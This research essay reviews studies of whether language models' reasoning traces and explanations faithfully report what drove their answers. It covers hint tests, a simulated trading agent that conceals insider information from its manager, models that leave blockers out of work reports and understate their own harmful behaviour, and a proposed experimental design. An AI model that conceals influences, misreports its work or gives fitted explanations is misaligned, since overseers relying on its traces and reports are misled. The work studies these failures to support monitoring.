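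Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing the wrong answers the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings fewer than 2% of their reasoning traces mentioned this. The traces often contained arguments that the wrong answer was right.

Anthropic pointed out that none of these questions was hard enough to require a trace. A comment on the researchers' summary, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, adds that a model can use an obvious hint within a single forward pass but would have to write out a long chain of reasoning. Later tests on 11 models support this. The models often followed simple hints without disclosing them, but rarely did so when using the hint required a calculation. According to *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, how much a model needs its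 trace also depends on the model and the task, and models don't always hide a hint even when they could.

The summary *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that models disclosed their use of a hint less often on the harder of two sets of questions, with relative drops of 44% for Claude and 32% for R1. This seems to suggest the opposite, but a harder question doesn't make a hint such as "The answer is A" any harder to copy.

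*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open models, using only hints that pointed to wrong answers. Models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and a Claude model judged that they acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of those traces. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model. R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit.

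The rate also depends on the judging method. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent only the unclear traces to a panel of models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For hints about a professor's opinion, the Claude judge gave 53.9% and the second method gave 97.3%. The phrase search counted any mention of the hint, while the Claude judge required the reasoning to depend on it. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues that faithfulness, measured this way, is not an objective property of a model.

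New results in August 2026 covered thirty models, including ten from Anthropic and ten from OpenAI. All thirty followed some wrong hints, though recent Claude models did so less often than older ones. The measured rate of disclosure depended heavily on which model judged the traces. An older Claude model put R1's disclosure rate close to Anthropic's 39%, while a newer one put it much higher. On the insulin question, the newer judge counted the trace as disclosing the hint because R1 had cited the code and then switched to B. The older judge did not, because R1 had argued against relying on the code.

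### Right hints and wrong hints

All thirty models were more likely to disclose a hint they had followed when it was wrong than when it was right, by a median of about 34 percentage points. The gap fell to about 21 points when any mention of the hint counted as disclosure, whether or not the reasoning depended on it.

Cornish and Rogers (*Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2025) found an even larger difference. They gave R1 445 puzzles about the order of objects, with a "dev note" stating that the correct answer was A. The note was wrong for 299 puzzles, and R1 mentioned it in 283 of them, or 94.6%. It was right for the other 146, and R1 mentioned it in two of those. When the hints were only a user's tentative opinion, R1 mentioned 29.8% of the wrong hints and 4% of the right ones. Unlike the other studies, this one counted every puzzle, whether or not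 the hint changed the answer.

The account view predicts something like this because it expects explanations where conduct looks like a problem, as when a model works out B but answers A. In a puzzle about birds on a branch, R1 worked out B, said that the note contradicted this, suggested perhaps counting from the other end, and answered A. A right answer doesn't need such an explanation, just as a guest doesn't need to explain accepting a cup of coffee.

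But R1 may have left the right hints out of its reasoning because it didn't need them, since it solved 444 of the 445 puzzles without any hint. Cornish and Rogers reply that R1 still had to choose to ignore the note, and that a faithful trace would have recorded this choice. That isn't convincing, since a student who has already solved a problem can leave a note unused without deciding to. Their better evidence is that R1 rechecked its work in about 62% of puzzles without a hint but only 45% when the dev note was right. The note probably made R1 recheck its work less, even though it didn't change the answers.

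In the thirty-model tests, a right hint counted only if the model had first answered the question wrongly, so the hint contradicted at least one of the model's own attempts. Some models would have answered correctly on a second try without the hint. Excluding questions that a model answered correctly in any of five attempts without a hint cut the median gap from 34 points to 19, but all thirty models still had a gap. Agreement with the model's own working therefore seems to explain part of the gap. For most models, the comparison is based on a few dozen questions with right hints.

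A wrong hint also gives the model more to work out. If it has reached B and then reads that the answer is A, it has to resolve the contradiction, and it does this in the trace. It may therefore mention the hint because it is using it, not because it needs an excuse. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) supports this explanation. The paper tested hints that gave the right answer and so called for no excuse. Models often acknowledged the hint less than 10% of the time when it stated the answer outright, but often more than 80% of the time when it was an equation they had to solve.

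If the mentions were excuses, one would also expect them in the reply, where the user can see them. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched traces and replies separately for words about the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong answer it pointed to:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the trace | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.4% |
| Only in the reply | 0.5% |
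| In neither | 11.8% |

A word search for mentions of wrong hints found matches in 93% of the reasoning traces from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and in none of its 819 replies. The percentages are approximate because the traces were much longer than the replies and the search counted ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation". They still suggest that most mentions of wrong hints in traces are not excuses meant for the user.

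The account view better explains what the models kept in their replies, since one can defend an answer by citing a professor but hardly by citing unauthorised access to the answer key. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the models mentioned it in both the trace and the reply in 58.8% of cases. When the hint came from unauthorised access, they mentioned it only in the trace in 62.7% of cases.

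### Whether leaving out a hint makes a trace unfaithful

The hint test treats a trace as unfaithful if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such a trace may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many layers and positions, so any description in a few sentences has to leave things out. The trace may still accurately describe other things that led to the answer.

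In Zaman and Srivastava's tests, three small models left the hint out of their written reasoning in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava then replaced each trace that omitted the hint with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Where the answer changed, the trace had helped to produce the original answer without mentioning the hint.

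They also argued that a model that leaves out the hint in one trace may mention it in another. They generated 128 traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention it:

faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

In this formula, n is the number of traces that led to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. If 2 out of 10 traces mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.2 and faithful@5 is 0.78. When the hint was a professor's opinion, faithful@16 was nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B and below 0.5 for two Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares, the score hardly rose with k. Zaman and Srivastava interpret a steep rise as a sign of incompleteness and a score that stays flat as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

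The measure can't support so strong a conclusion, because it rises with k whenever any traces mention the hint. If 5% of traces do, the chance of finding at least one among 16 is about 56%. If 0.1% do, it is under 2%. A difference in how often models mention each hint could therefore produce both the steep line and the flat one. The model that judged the traces was also unreliable. Compared with the researchers' own labels, it missed about two-thirds of the mentions, and about two-thirds of those it reported were mistaken. A user who reads one trace also doesn't benefit from mentions that might appear in the other 15.

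Their better evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, given a prompt and a trace:

direct effect = average of [p(prompt with hint, old trace) − p(prompt without hint, old trace)]

indirect effect = average of [p(prompt without hint, new trace) − p(prompt without hint, old trace)]

The model wrote the old trace without the hint, and wrote the new trace with the hint but didn't mention it. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, meaning that the new trace still made the hinted answer more likely when it was moved to a prompt without the hint. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was metadata that gave away the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was black squares.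 *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information can nudge the choices a model makes as it reasons, while the result still looks plausible to someone searching for logical holes.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint doesn't prove a trace unfaithful. But an incomplete explanation can mislead as badly as a false one. For example, the late employee's explanation would be misleading if she had also overslept but mentioned only her cancelled train.

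### The same facts for opposite answers

If a trace gives the reasons for an answer, it should change when the answer does. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this with 200 factual questions and eight models. Each model received a document containing a wrong answer and had to reason step by step before choosing between the document and its own knowledge. One prompt presented the document as a source the user had found. Another told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

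In 71 cases, the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under these two prompts. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" from the reasoning, then scored how similar the two pieces were. The average was 0.784, which is 96% of the 0.817 average for cases where the two answers agreed. Reasoning about unrelated questions averaged 0.140.

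One question was about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, whom the document called a politician. Both times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled a Japanese astronomer who had helped discover a comet in 1965 and taught the guitar. Once it added that another Tsutomu Seki might have been a politician and went along with the document, and the other time it rejected the document. Jeripity Venkata calls reciting facts this way a "knowledge display" and argues that people who monitor models should pay more attention to the model's stated confidence. On obscure subjects, the models gave higher confidence ratings when they had known the answer beforehand, but this explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratings.

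The recited facts evidently didn't determine which answer the model gave. But the phrases that Jeripity Venkata removed are the ones a model would use to explain why it sided with the document. Two judges who reach opposite verdicts in the same case will also repeat most of the same facts, and their reasons will be in the few sentences that differ. The study also didn't change any of the reasoning to see whether the answer would change too. GPT-4o didn't fit the pattern, though it had only 12 pairs. In the five that Jeripity Venkata read, it stated specific facts when the prompt presented the document as a source the user had found, and admitted that it didn't know when the prompt told it to use its own knowledge.

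Three of the models also produced internal reasoning separate from the reasoning in their replies. When two answers were opposite, their internal reasoning was less similar (0.709) than the reasoning in the replies (0.787), mostly because of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The replies may have obscured a difference that was still present in the internal reasoning.

### Telling work from presentation

A single trace can contain both reasoning that the model uses to reach its answer and text that presents an answer it has already reached. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that take a model's internal states as input) to predict the final answer while R1 and GPT-OSS-120B were still reasoning. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could identify the answer long before another model could infer it from the text. On hard science questions,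 the models did much more of the reasoning as they wrote. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easy set and 30% on the hard one, with similar accuracy.

Cornish and Rogers took R1's "Hmm" and "Wait no" as imitations of human speech, because a model doesn't need them. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probes detected a large shift in the expected answer. The wording may well be borrowed from people, but it can still mark a real change in the expected answer.

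Another way to find the point where the answer is settled is to cut the trace off at successive points and ask for the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) used this method to label the steps in traces from mathematics problems, then trained probes to recognise that point. In most settings the probes found it more than 90% of the time, even on logic puzzles and science questions unlike their training problems. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) trained models to write fewer steps after that point. In three of four subject areas, the traces became 4% to 19% shorter and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

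A reasoning step can be useful even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged. If a model checks its sum and finds no mistake, removing the check doesn't change that answer, but the check would have mattered if the sum had been wrong. The only way to tell useful checks from padding is to remove such steps across many problems and see whether accuracy falls. Later steps that did nothing to produce the answer may also describe accurately how the model reached it.

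For a particular trace, the best test is to change a passage and generate the rest many times. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts models at different points in a trace to find out which sentences pass on a hint's influence, and whether that influence appears in one illogical jump or builds up gradually. For the insulin question, one could delete R1's arguments for a guardian, keep the grading code in the prompt, and have R1 answer at once so that it can't write them again. If R1 chose B less often, the arguments were part of how it reached B. If it chose B just as often, they probably did little except give the reply a reason a doctor might accept.

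## How to test what an explanation depends on

R1 chose a guardian in the insulin case, and no later question can change what led to that choice. A doctor, the hospital's lawyer and an auditor looking for cheating could each take a copy of the conversation ending with R1's answer and ask R1 why it gave that answer. If they consistently got different reasons, the questions would have caused the difference, because everything before them was the same. Researchers could then find conversations in which something else led R1 to the same answer, and check whether its reasons differed there too.

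Few researchers have run even the first half of this experiment on a model's reasons for its own decisions, and nobody seems to have published all of it. Most relevant studies either change the question and let the decision change with it, or keep the model's behavior fixed but ask about something other than reasons.

### Keeping the decision fixed

Asking a model to explain its choice can change the choice. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) describes an experiment with 90 sets of prompts about affordable housing. Each set asked for a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, and an explanation followed by a choice. When the explanation came first, the choice matched the one made without an explanation 79.4% of the time for the open model Qwen 2.5 14B, 70.3% for Phi-4 14B and 64.7% for Gemma 3 12B. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports similar shifts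 in choices between risky options, although the choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and two other reasoning models hardly changed.

According to *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), telling a model to speak as an underwriter or to write to the applicant can also change both the explanation and the credit decision. Anyone comparing explanations from the two prompts might then be comparing reasons for different decisions.

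The remedy is to let the model answer first, save the conversation and ask each question in a separate copy. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) used this method on a simulated legal witness. For each of 300 case contexts, the researchers made five copies of the same session and asked a different form of question in each. Answers to open questions were 89.3 words longer than answers to closed ones and contained more hedging. The witness was testifying about a case rather than explaining its own decision, but the procedure would work for either.

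### Asking models to disclose more

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, planted hints toward wrong options in multiple-choice questions and varied how firmly the prompt asked for disclosure. Across 11 models, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials with an ordinary prompt, 21.8% when the prompt said that someone was monitoring the reasoning, and 100% when the prompt told the models to look for hints and state what they found.

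In a smaller experiment, that instruction also raised the share of trials in which models chose the hinted option from 29.5% to 53.2%, so some of the extra disclosures were about different decisions. When Mehta gave the same instruction with questions that had no hint, the scoring program counted a reported hint in 150 of 220 trials, or 68.2%. But the program searched for words such as "hint" and "metadata", so it would have counted "I see no hints here" as a report. Nobody checked its results by hand, and the true rate of false reports may be much lower.

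Mehta also asked about hints in a new turn after the answer, which does keep the decision fixed. After ordinary prompts, models said they had noticed a hint 99.4% of the time. Mehta takes this to mean they deliberately left it out of their reasoning, but acknowledges that the question itself may have prompted the admission. A model could also have found the hint only when asked, by rereading the text.

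Mehta's figures on this point are hard to reconcile. In 382 cases, a model followed a hint without mentioning it. Mehta classes 317 of these as denied in the follow-up and 65 as admitted. The follow-up asked both whether the model had noticed the hint and whether the hint had influenced it, so some models may have admitted noticing the hint but denied that it influenced them.

When told that "a user who is usually correct" believed an answer, models in Mehta's study followed the hint in 45.5% of trials, more often than any of six other kinds, and mentioned it in 43.6%. According to Mehta's abstract, models also report hints about user preferences least, but they mentioned three other kinds less often, including a label reading "high confidence" (36.4%). They followed an answer attributed to a textbook nearly as often as one attributed to the user, in 40.9% of trials, but mentioned the textbook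 in 71.8%. A textbook is a more respectable reason than a user's opinion, so we would expect this difference if stated reasons are accounts made for the conversation. However, each figure comes from about 110 trials and includes those in which the model ignored the hint.

Instructions can also affect what models report about practical work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the heading "Blocker Deception", but the improvement would also be expected if the models had lacked a cue that the user wanted to know about obstacles. If the instructions were in place before the work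 began, they may have changed how the models worked as well as what they reported.

Asking models for a reason can make them give one more often without making the reasons less accurate. In a pilot study, Rastogi found that models rejected an option by citing a fact as missing from its profile in 20.8% of items unprompted, and in 72.5% when asked which option they had ruled out and what was missing. Accuracy on the underlying questions was nearly the same (68.4% and 68.2%), as was the share of specific reasons that the profile contradicted (31.6% without the question and 31.8% with it).

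In other cases, the content of an explanation seems to come from the question. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a "confession" from a control model that had learned from a harmless teacher and had no planted flaw. The model still gave a specific and sinister account of wanting to maximise engagement and data, with details that came largely from the question.

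Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. Lee then told the models the true ages and asked what had led to their choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. Yet when it saw the answers without any background, it was the least accurate model. It got 23% right, compared with 33% expected by chance, and its average confidence was 88%.

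DeepSeek's explanation may well be true, since the model usually assigned the teenager's formal answer to an adult. But Lee gave every model the true ages, so the experiment doesn't show how DeepSeek would have explained a correct match if told it was wrong. If it had also attributed that match to stereotyping, its explanation would have depended on the correction rather than on having made a mistake.

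### Changing who asks and what they know

Shkolnikov varied what the person asking already knew. The two open models from the secret-choice game played Alpha, an automated trader that had received a tip about a merger and traded on it before the news was public. They had to answer "Did non-public information reach you before the announcement?" in a report to Alpha's manager, Amy. In some prompts Amy knew only what was in the report, and in others she had already seen the tip.

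Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the concealing answer before the software picked a token. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points stronger when Amy, the recipient, had not heard about the tip than when she had, and Qwen's was 13 points stronger. The trade was the same in both versions, so Amy's knowledge affected what the models were inclined to say about it. People often leave out what their listener already knows, but these models were more inclined to admit to the tip when Amy knew about it, as a person might be when there is no point in denying it.

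The effect depended heavily on the questions' wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the questions were framed positively, but 8 and 1 when they were framed negatively. A test with only negative questions would have found almost nothing in Qwen. The experiment also asked yes-or-no questions about a character's conduct, so it is evidence about disclosure rather than about reasons.

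Researchers can also vary the stakes. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), models acted as attackers in a simulation and then answered questions about a log of their actions. The questions differed in how strongly they presented the log as a record of real events. Because the log stays the same, this design could show whether a model explains an act differently when the act appears to have had real victims.

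Models may give franker answers when the question isn't about them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models understated their own harmful behaviour when asked how they would act in a described situation. Asking about AI assistants in general removed most of the understatement. But the general answers still predicted each model's own behaviour poorly, with a correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.04 for direct questions.

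Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, kept a situation fixed and changed only its description. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, they rated how unpleasant their current state was, from 1 to 7. They could use a tool described as clearing their internal buffers and restoring equilibrium, though it did nothing for the task. Immediately after they used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. Opus's ratings fell by 1.48 points, but did not fall after a neutral status check. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even when they were told to ignore such language.

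Szeider argues that a faithful report should stay the same if only the wording around it changes. He recognises, however, that the tool's description is part of the text the model processes, so it may have changed the state being reported as well as the report. Explanations of past decisions are easier to test in this respect, because a question asked after the model has answered can change its explanation but not the decision's causes.

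Differences between explanations that seem to come from the audience can also come from length. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied explanations of decisions made by rule systems, such as whether a family qualifies for public housing. In one case, a family had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify it. Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. That reason was true, but a family that reduced its assets and applied again would still be refused because of the home.

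Arunkumar V counted an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it cited could reverse the decision without altering the person's request. Nine of 11 small open models gave useful explanations more often when the prompt asked for an explanation to the applicant, at any length, instead of a short note for an audit log. The rate barely changed for two stronger models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Arunkumar V then tested three of the small models by changing the audience but keeping the limit of two to four sentences. This changed the rate of useful explanations by −0.03 to +0.04, while removing the limit raised it by 0.10 to 0.25.

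Lederman and Mahowald had a similar problem when they injected concepts into a model. At early layers, the model detected injections more often when asked about itself than when a longer prompt asked about another AI model, and they took this as evidence of direct access. But its detection rate at those layers was also low when they asked longer questions about the model itself.

### Two causes and two suggestions

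A better test would vary the cause of the decision separately from the question. Suppose researchers train two copies of a chatbot to choose between job candidates. One copy gives most weight to experience and the other to languages, much as Plunkett and colleagues gave GPT-4o hidden preferences. Tim has more experience than Arya, and only he speaks Spanish, so both copies pick him.

The researchers would first check what caused each choice by removing one fact and running the prompt again. If they remove Tim's extra experience, the first copy should switch to Arya and the second should not. If they remove his Spanish, the reverse should happen. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) used such reruns to measure how race and gender affected a model's decisions in individual cases.

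Asking a model to answer as if it did not know a fact is no substitute for withholding the fact. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 to answer as if it did not know a person's race and gender, its answers moved further from those it gave when it was not given them. The average distance, measured in the log-odds of "yes" against "no", rose from 3.85 with no instruction to 9.24 with it.

Next, the researchers save each conversation after the answer "Tim" and make two copies. In one, the manager says, "I imagine it was his experience. Why did you pick Tim over Arya?" In the other, she says the same about his Spanish. The suggestion should not challenge the decision, because pressure to reconsider made most models in Wu's study give in. The researchers repeat each version many times and count how often the explanation cites experience. Here are some invented results:

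| What caused the choice | Manager suggests experience | Manager suggests Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Spanish | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Let p(c, s) be the rate of citing experience when the cause is c and the suggestion is s, with E for experience and S for Spanish. The effect of the computation is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of the conversation is the average difference between the columns:

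computation = ½ [(p(E, E) − p(S, E)) + (p(E, S) − p(S, S))] = ½ [(0.90 − 0.70) + (0.40 − 0.20)] = 0.20

conversation = ½ [(p(E, E) − p(E, S)) + (p(S, E) − p(S, S))] = ½ [(0.90 − 0.40) + (0.70 − 0.20)] = 0.50

So changing what caused the choice moves the explanation by 20 percentage points, and changing what the manager suggests moves it by 50. The explanation is partly a report, because a different cause would have changed it more often than chance, but it is also an account fitted to what the manager said. If the rows had been identical, it would have been an account with no sign of being a report. Identical columns would have meant that the suggestion made no difference, though the explanation could still have been an account in some other way.

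The size of the conversation effect doesn't determine how often the explanations are true. If every reply cites either experience or Spanish, but not both, the four rates of correct explanations are 0.90, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.80, which average 0.60. The explanation is correct 85% of the time when the manager happens to suggest the true cause, and 35% of the time when the manager suggests the wrong one. A manager who suggested the true cause would have good reason to think the chatbot can report why it chose Tim, but its explanations would be correct mostly because they follow the manager's suggestion.

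In this example, the suggestion has the same effect whatever the actual cause. In real results, the effect may differ between causes. A model might accept a wrong suggestion when its own preference was weak and reject it when the preference was strong. The averages would not show this, so the researchers should report all four rates.

With 100 independent replies in each cell, the standard error of the computation effect is:

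½ √[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 100] ≈ 0.042

This gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.28. But a hundred replies about Tim and Arya are evidence only about that pair, so the researchers would need to test many pairs of candidates and several trained copies of the model.

Comparing the rows is similar to Phi-CCT, which relates mentions of an influence to whether the influence mattered. Comparing the columns also measures how much the explanation depends on the person asking. Unlike in the test of whether a model keeps a commitment, the model never has to decide again.

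Because training sets the cause, both copies can read the same CVs, and an outsider can't tell from the text which cause was at work. If the researchers used hints in the prompt instead, the two transcripts would differ, and a second model might identify the cause by reading them. The researchers would then need to give that model the same transcripts and questions, and check whether the first model's explanations matched the cause more closely than the second model's did.

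Asking each copy a neutral question, "Why did you pick Tim over Arya?", would show what it says without a suggestion. Another version could attribute the suggestion to someone outside the conversation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models adopt claims from other sources in much the same way as claims from the user, and that they more often side with an apparently reliable source when it contradicts the user. A conversation effect of 0.50 might therefore arise because a model with little information about its own choice treats the manager's suggestion as evidence, rather than because it is trying to please her.

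Scoring can also introduce errors. A keyword search would find "experience" in "You mention his experience, but it was his Spanish", even though the sentence doesn't cite experience as the cause. Rastogi found that an early program for reading models' choices returned the option the model had just rejected in 17.1% of checkable responses. That error would have made six effects appear statistically significant instead of four.

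### When different explanations are both true

People can mean different things by the same question. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly answered, "because that's where the money is." Besch and Gerstenberg use this story in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’* to show that an explanation depends on a contrast. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks at all.

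The same could happen with Tim if the manager asks why the chatbot picked him over Arya and the finance director asks why it recommended interviewing anyone. "He has more experience than Arya" could be a true answer to the manager, and "he meets every requirement for the job" could be a true answer to the director. If researchers recorded only that the explanation changed with the person asking, they would find a large conversation effect even though neither answer was false.

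Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people work out the contrast in a why-question when nobody states it. In one of their stories, Sally opens a window. "Why did Sally open the window?" could mean why Sally and not Frank opened it, why she didn't leave it closed, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. About 50 people chose what they thought the questioner meant, and others judged what could have happened instead. Across 15 versions of five stories, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.82.

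Language models were less consistent. Llama-3.1-70B's most common choice matched people's in 12 of 15 cases and GPT-5.2's in 10, but those of two smaller models matched in only 6 and 5. A model may therefore give a true answer to a different question from the one the person meant. Besch and Gerstenberg recommend stating the contrast when talking to chatbots, so the manager in the test asks why the chatbot picked Tim *over Arya*.

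An earlier question can also change what a later one seems to mean. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) describes a task in which a model can see every block but a director can see only some of them. Models that had first answered a question about the director's view tended to answer a later question about their own move from their own view, as if it were about what the first question had left out. They rarely did this when the second question was about what the director meant. The models could report the director's view correctly, so their choices did not come from failing to understand it. In the test with Tim, each copy of the conversation should therefore contain only one question about the choice.

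Stating the contrast doesn't remove every innocent difference between explanations, because a choice with two real causes still has two true explanations. The reruns are meant to exclude such cases by finding choices where one fact mattered and the other did not. Researchers studying recipient design could instead keep the cases with two real causes and see which cause the model mentions to Tim, to Arya and to the manager, and whether it leaves out the one each of them would need to know.

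### Changing the model's internal states

Even a large difference between the rows could come from a causal bypass, in which the copy trained to value experience separately learned to talk about experience. To check, the researchers could suppress the trained preference for experience while the model processes the CVs and the answer, then restore it before the manager's question. They would keep the word "Tim" in the transcript. If the model then cited experience less often, its explanation would depend partly on the states it had when it answered. If the rate stayed the same, the explanation would probably depend on something else.

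Researchers could also intervene on the conversation's influence. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) identified a small set of attention heads in early layers that carry a user's stated opinion to the end of the prompt, where it biases the answer. Switching off those heads while the model reads "I imagine it was his experience" might shrink the conversation effect. If the computation effect stayed at 0.20, the two influences would be at least partly separable. If it disappeared too, the model might be using the same heads to bring information about the earlier choice into its explanation.

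Chen and colleagues studied models' answers, not their explanations, so the same heads may not matter for explanations. They also found that a separate set of heads responds to pushback that states no opinion, such as "Are you sure?" A test that uses suggestions may therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a user only sounds doubtful.

An intervention can show that something can affect the output without showing that it usually does. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, removing a model's written reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing the reasoning with an incorrect version changed answers more often, and on one task it changed over half of the answers for every model. Similarly, inserting a strong preference for Spanish might make the model talk about Spanish even if its ordinary explanations don't depend on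 such preferences. Researchers should also remove the model's existing preference and see whether the explanation changes.

### What recorded conversations add

Experimenters choose which questions to ask and may miss the ones that matter to users. The laptop user in Erdal's collection never asked why the links were dead, but GPT-3.5 gave a reason after the user complained. An experiment that used only "why" questions would have missed this. Close analysis of real conversations can identify what people do to get an explanation, including complaining, accusing and repeating themselves.

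The person's next turn can also show how they understood the explanation, and conversation analysts use it as evidence of this. Suppose the chatbot says that Tim meets the requirements, and the manager replies, "No, I mean why not Arya?" Her correction shows that the chatbot answered the wrong question. Researchers who scored only the first reply would record that the chatbot failed to cite experience, even if it correctly gave experience as the reason in its next reply.

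Researchers lose some of this evidence when they transcribe a conversation. Besch and Gerstenberg note that stressing a word can reveal the contrast a speaker has in mind. Someone who asks "Why did *Sally* open the window?" may be comparing Sally with Frank, while someone who asks "Why did Sally open the *window*?" may be comparing the window with the air conditioning. A pause before the manager says "okay" might also suggest that she doubts the explanation, but in a transcript the word looks like acceptance.

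A recorded conversation can't show what the chatbot would have said to a different question, or after the same choice with a different cause, so it fills only one cell of the table. Researchers could fill in more cells by cutting a recording off just before the user asks for an explanation and continuing it with other questions. They would need the same version of the model and all the text it had processed, including any hidden reasoning. OpenAI has replaced the models in WildChat, so researchers would do better to record people using an open model that they can keep. The user's actual question would then be one column, and researchers could add the others.
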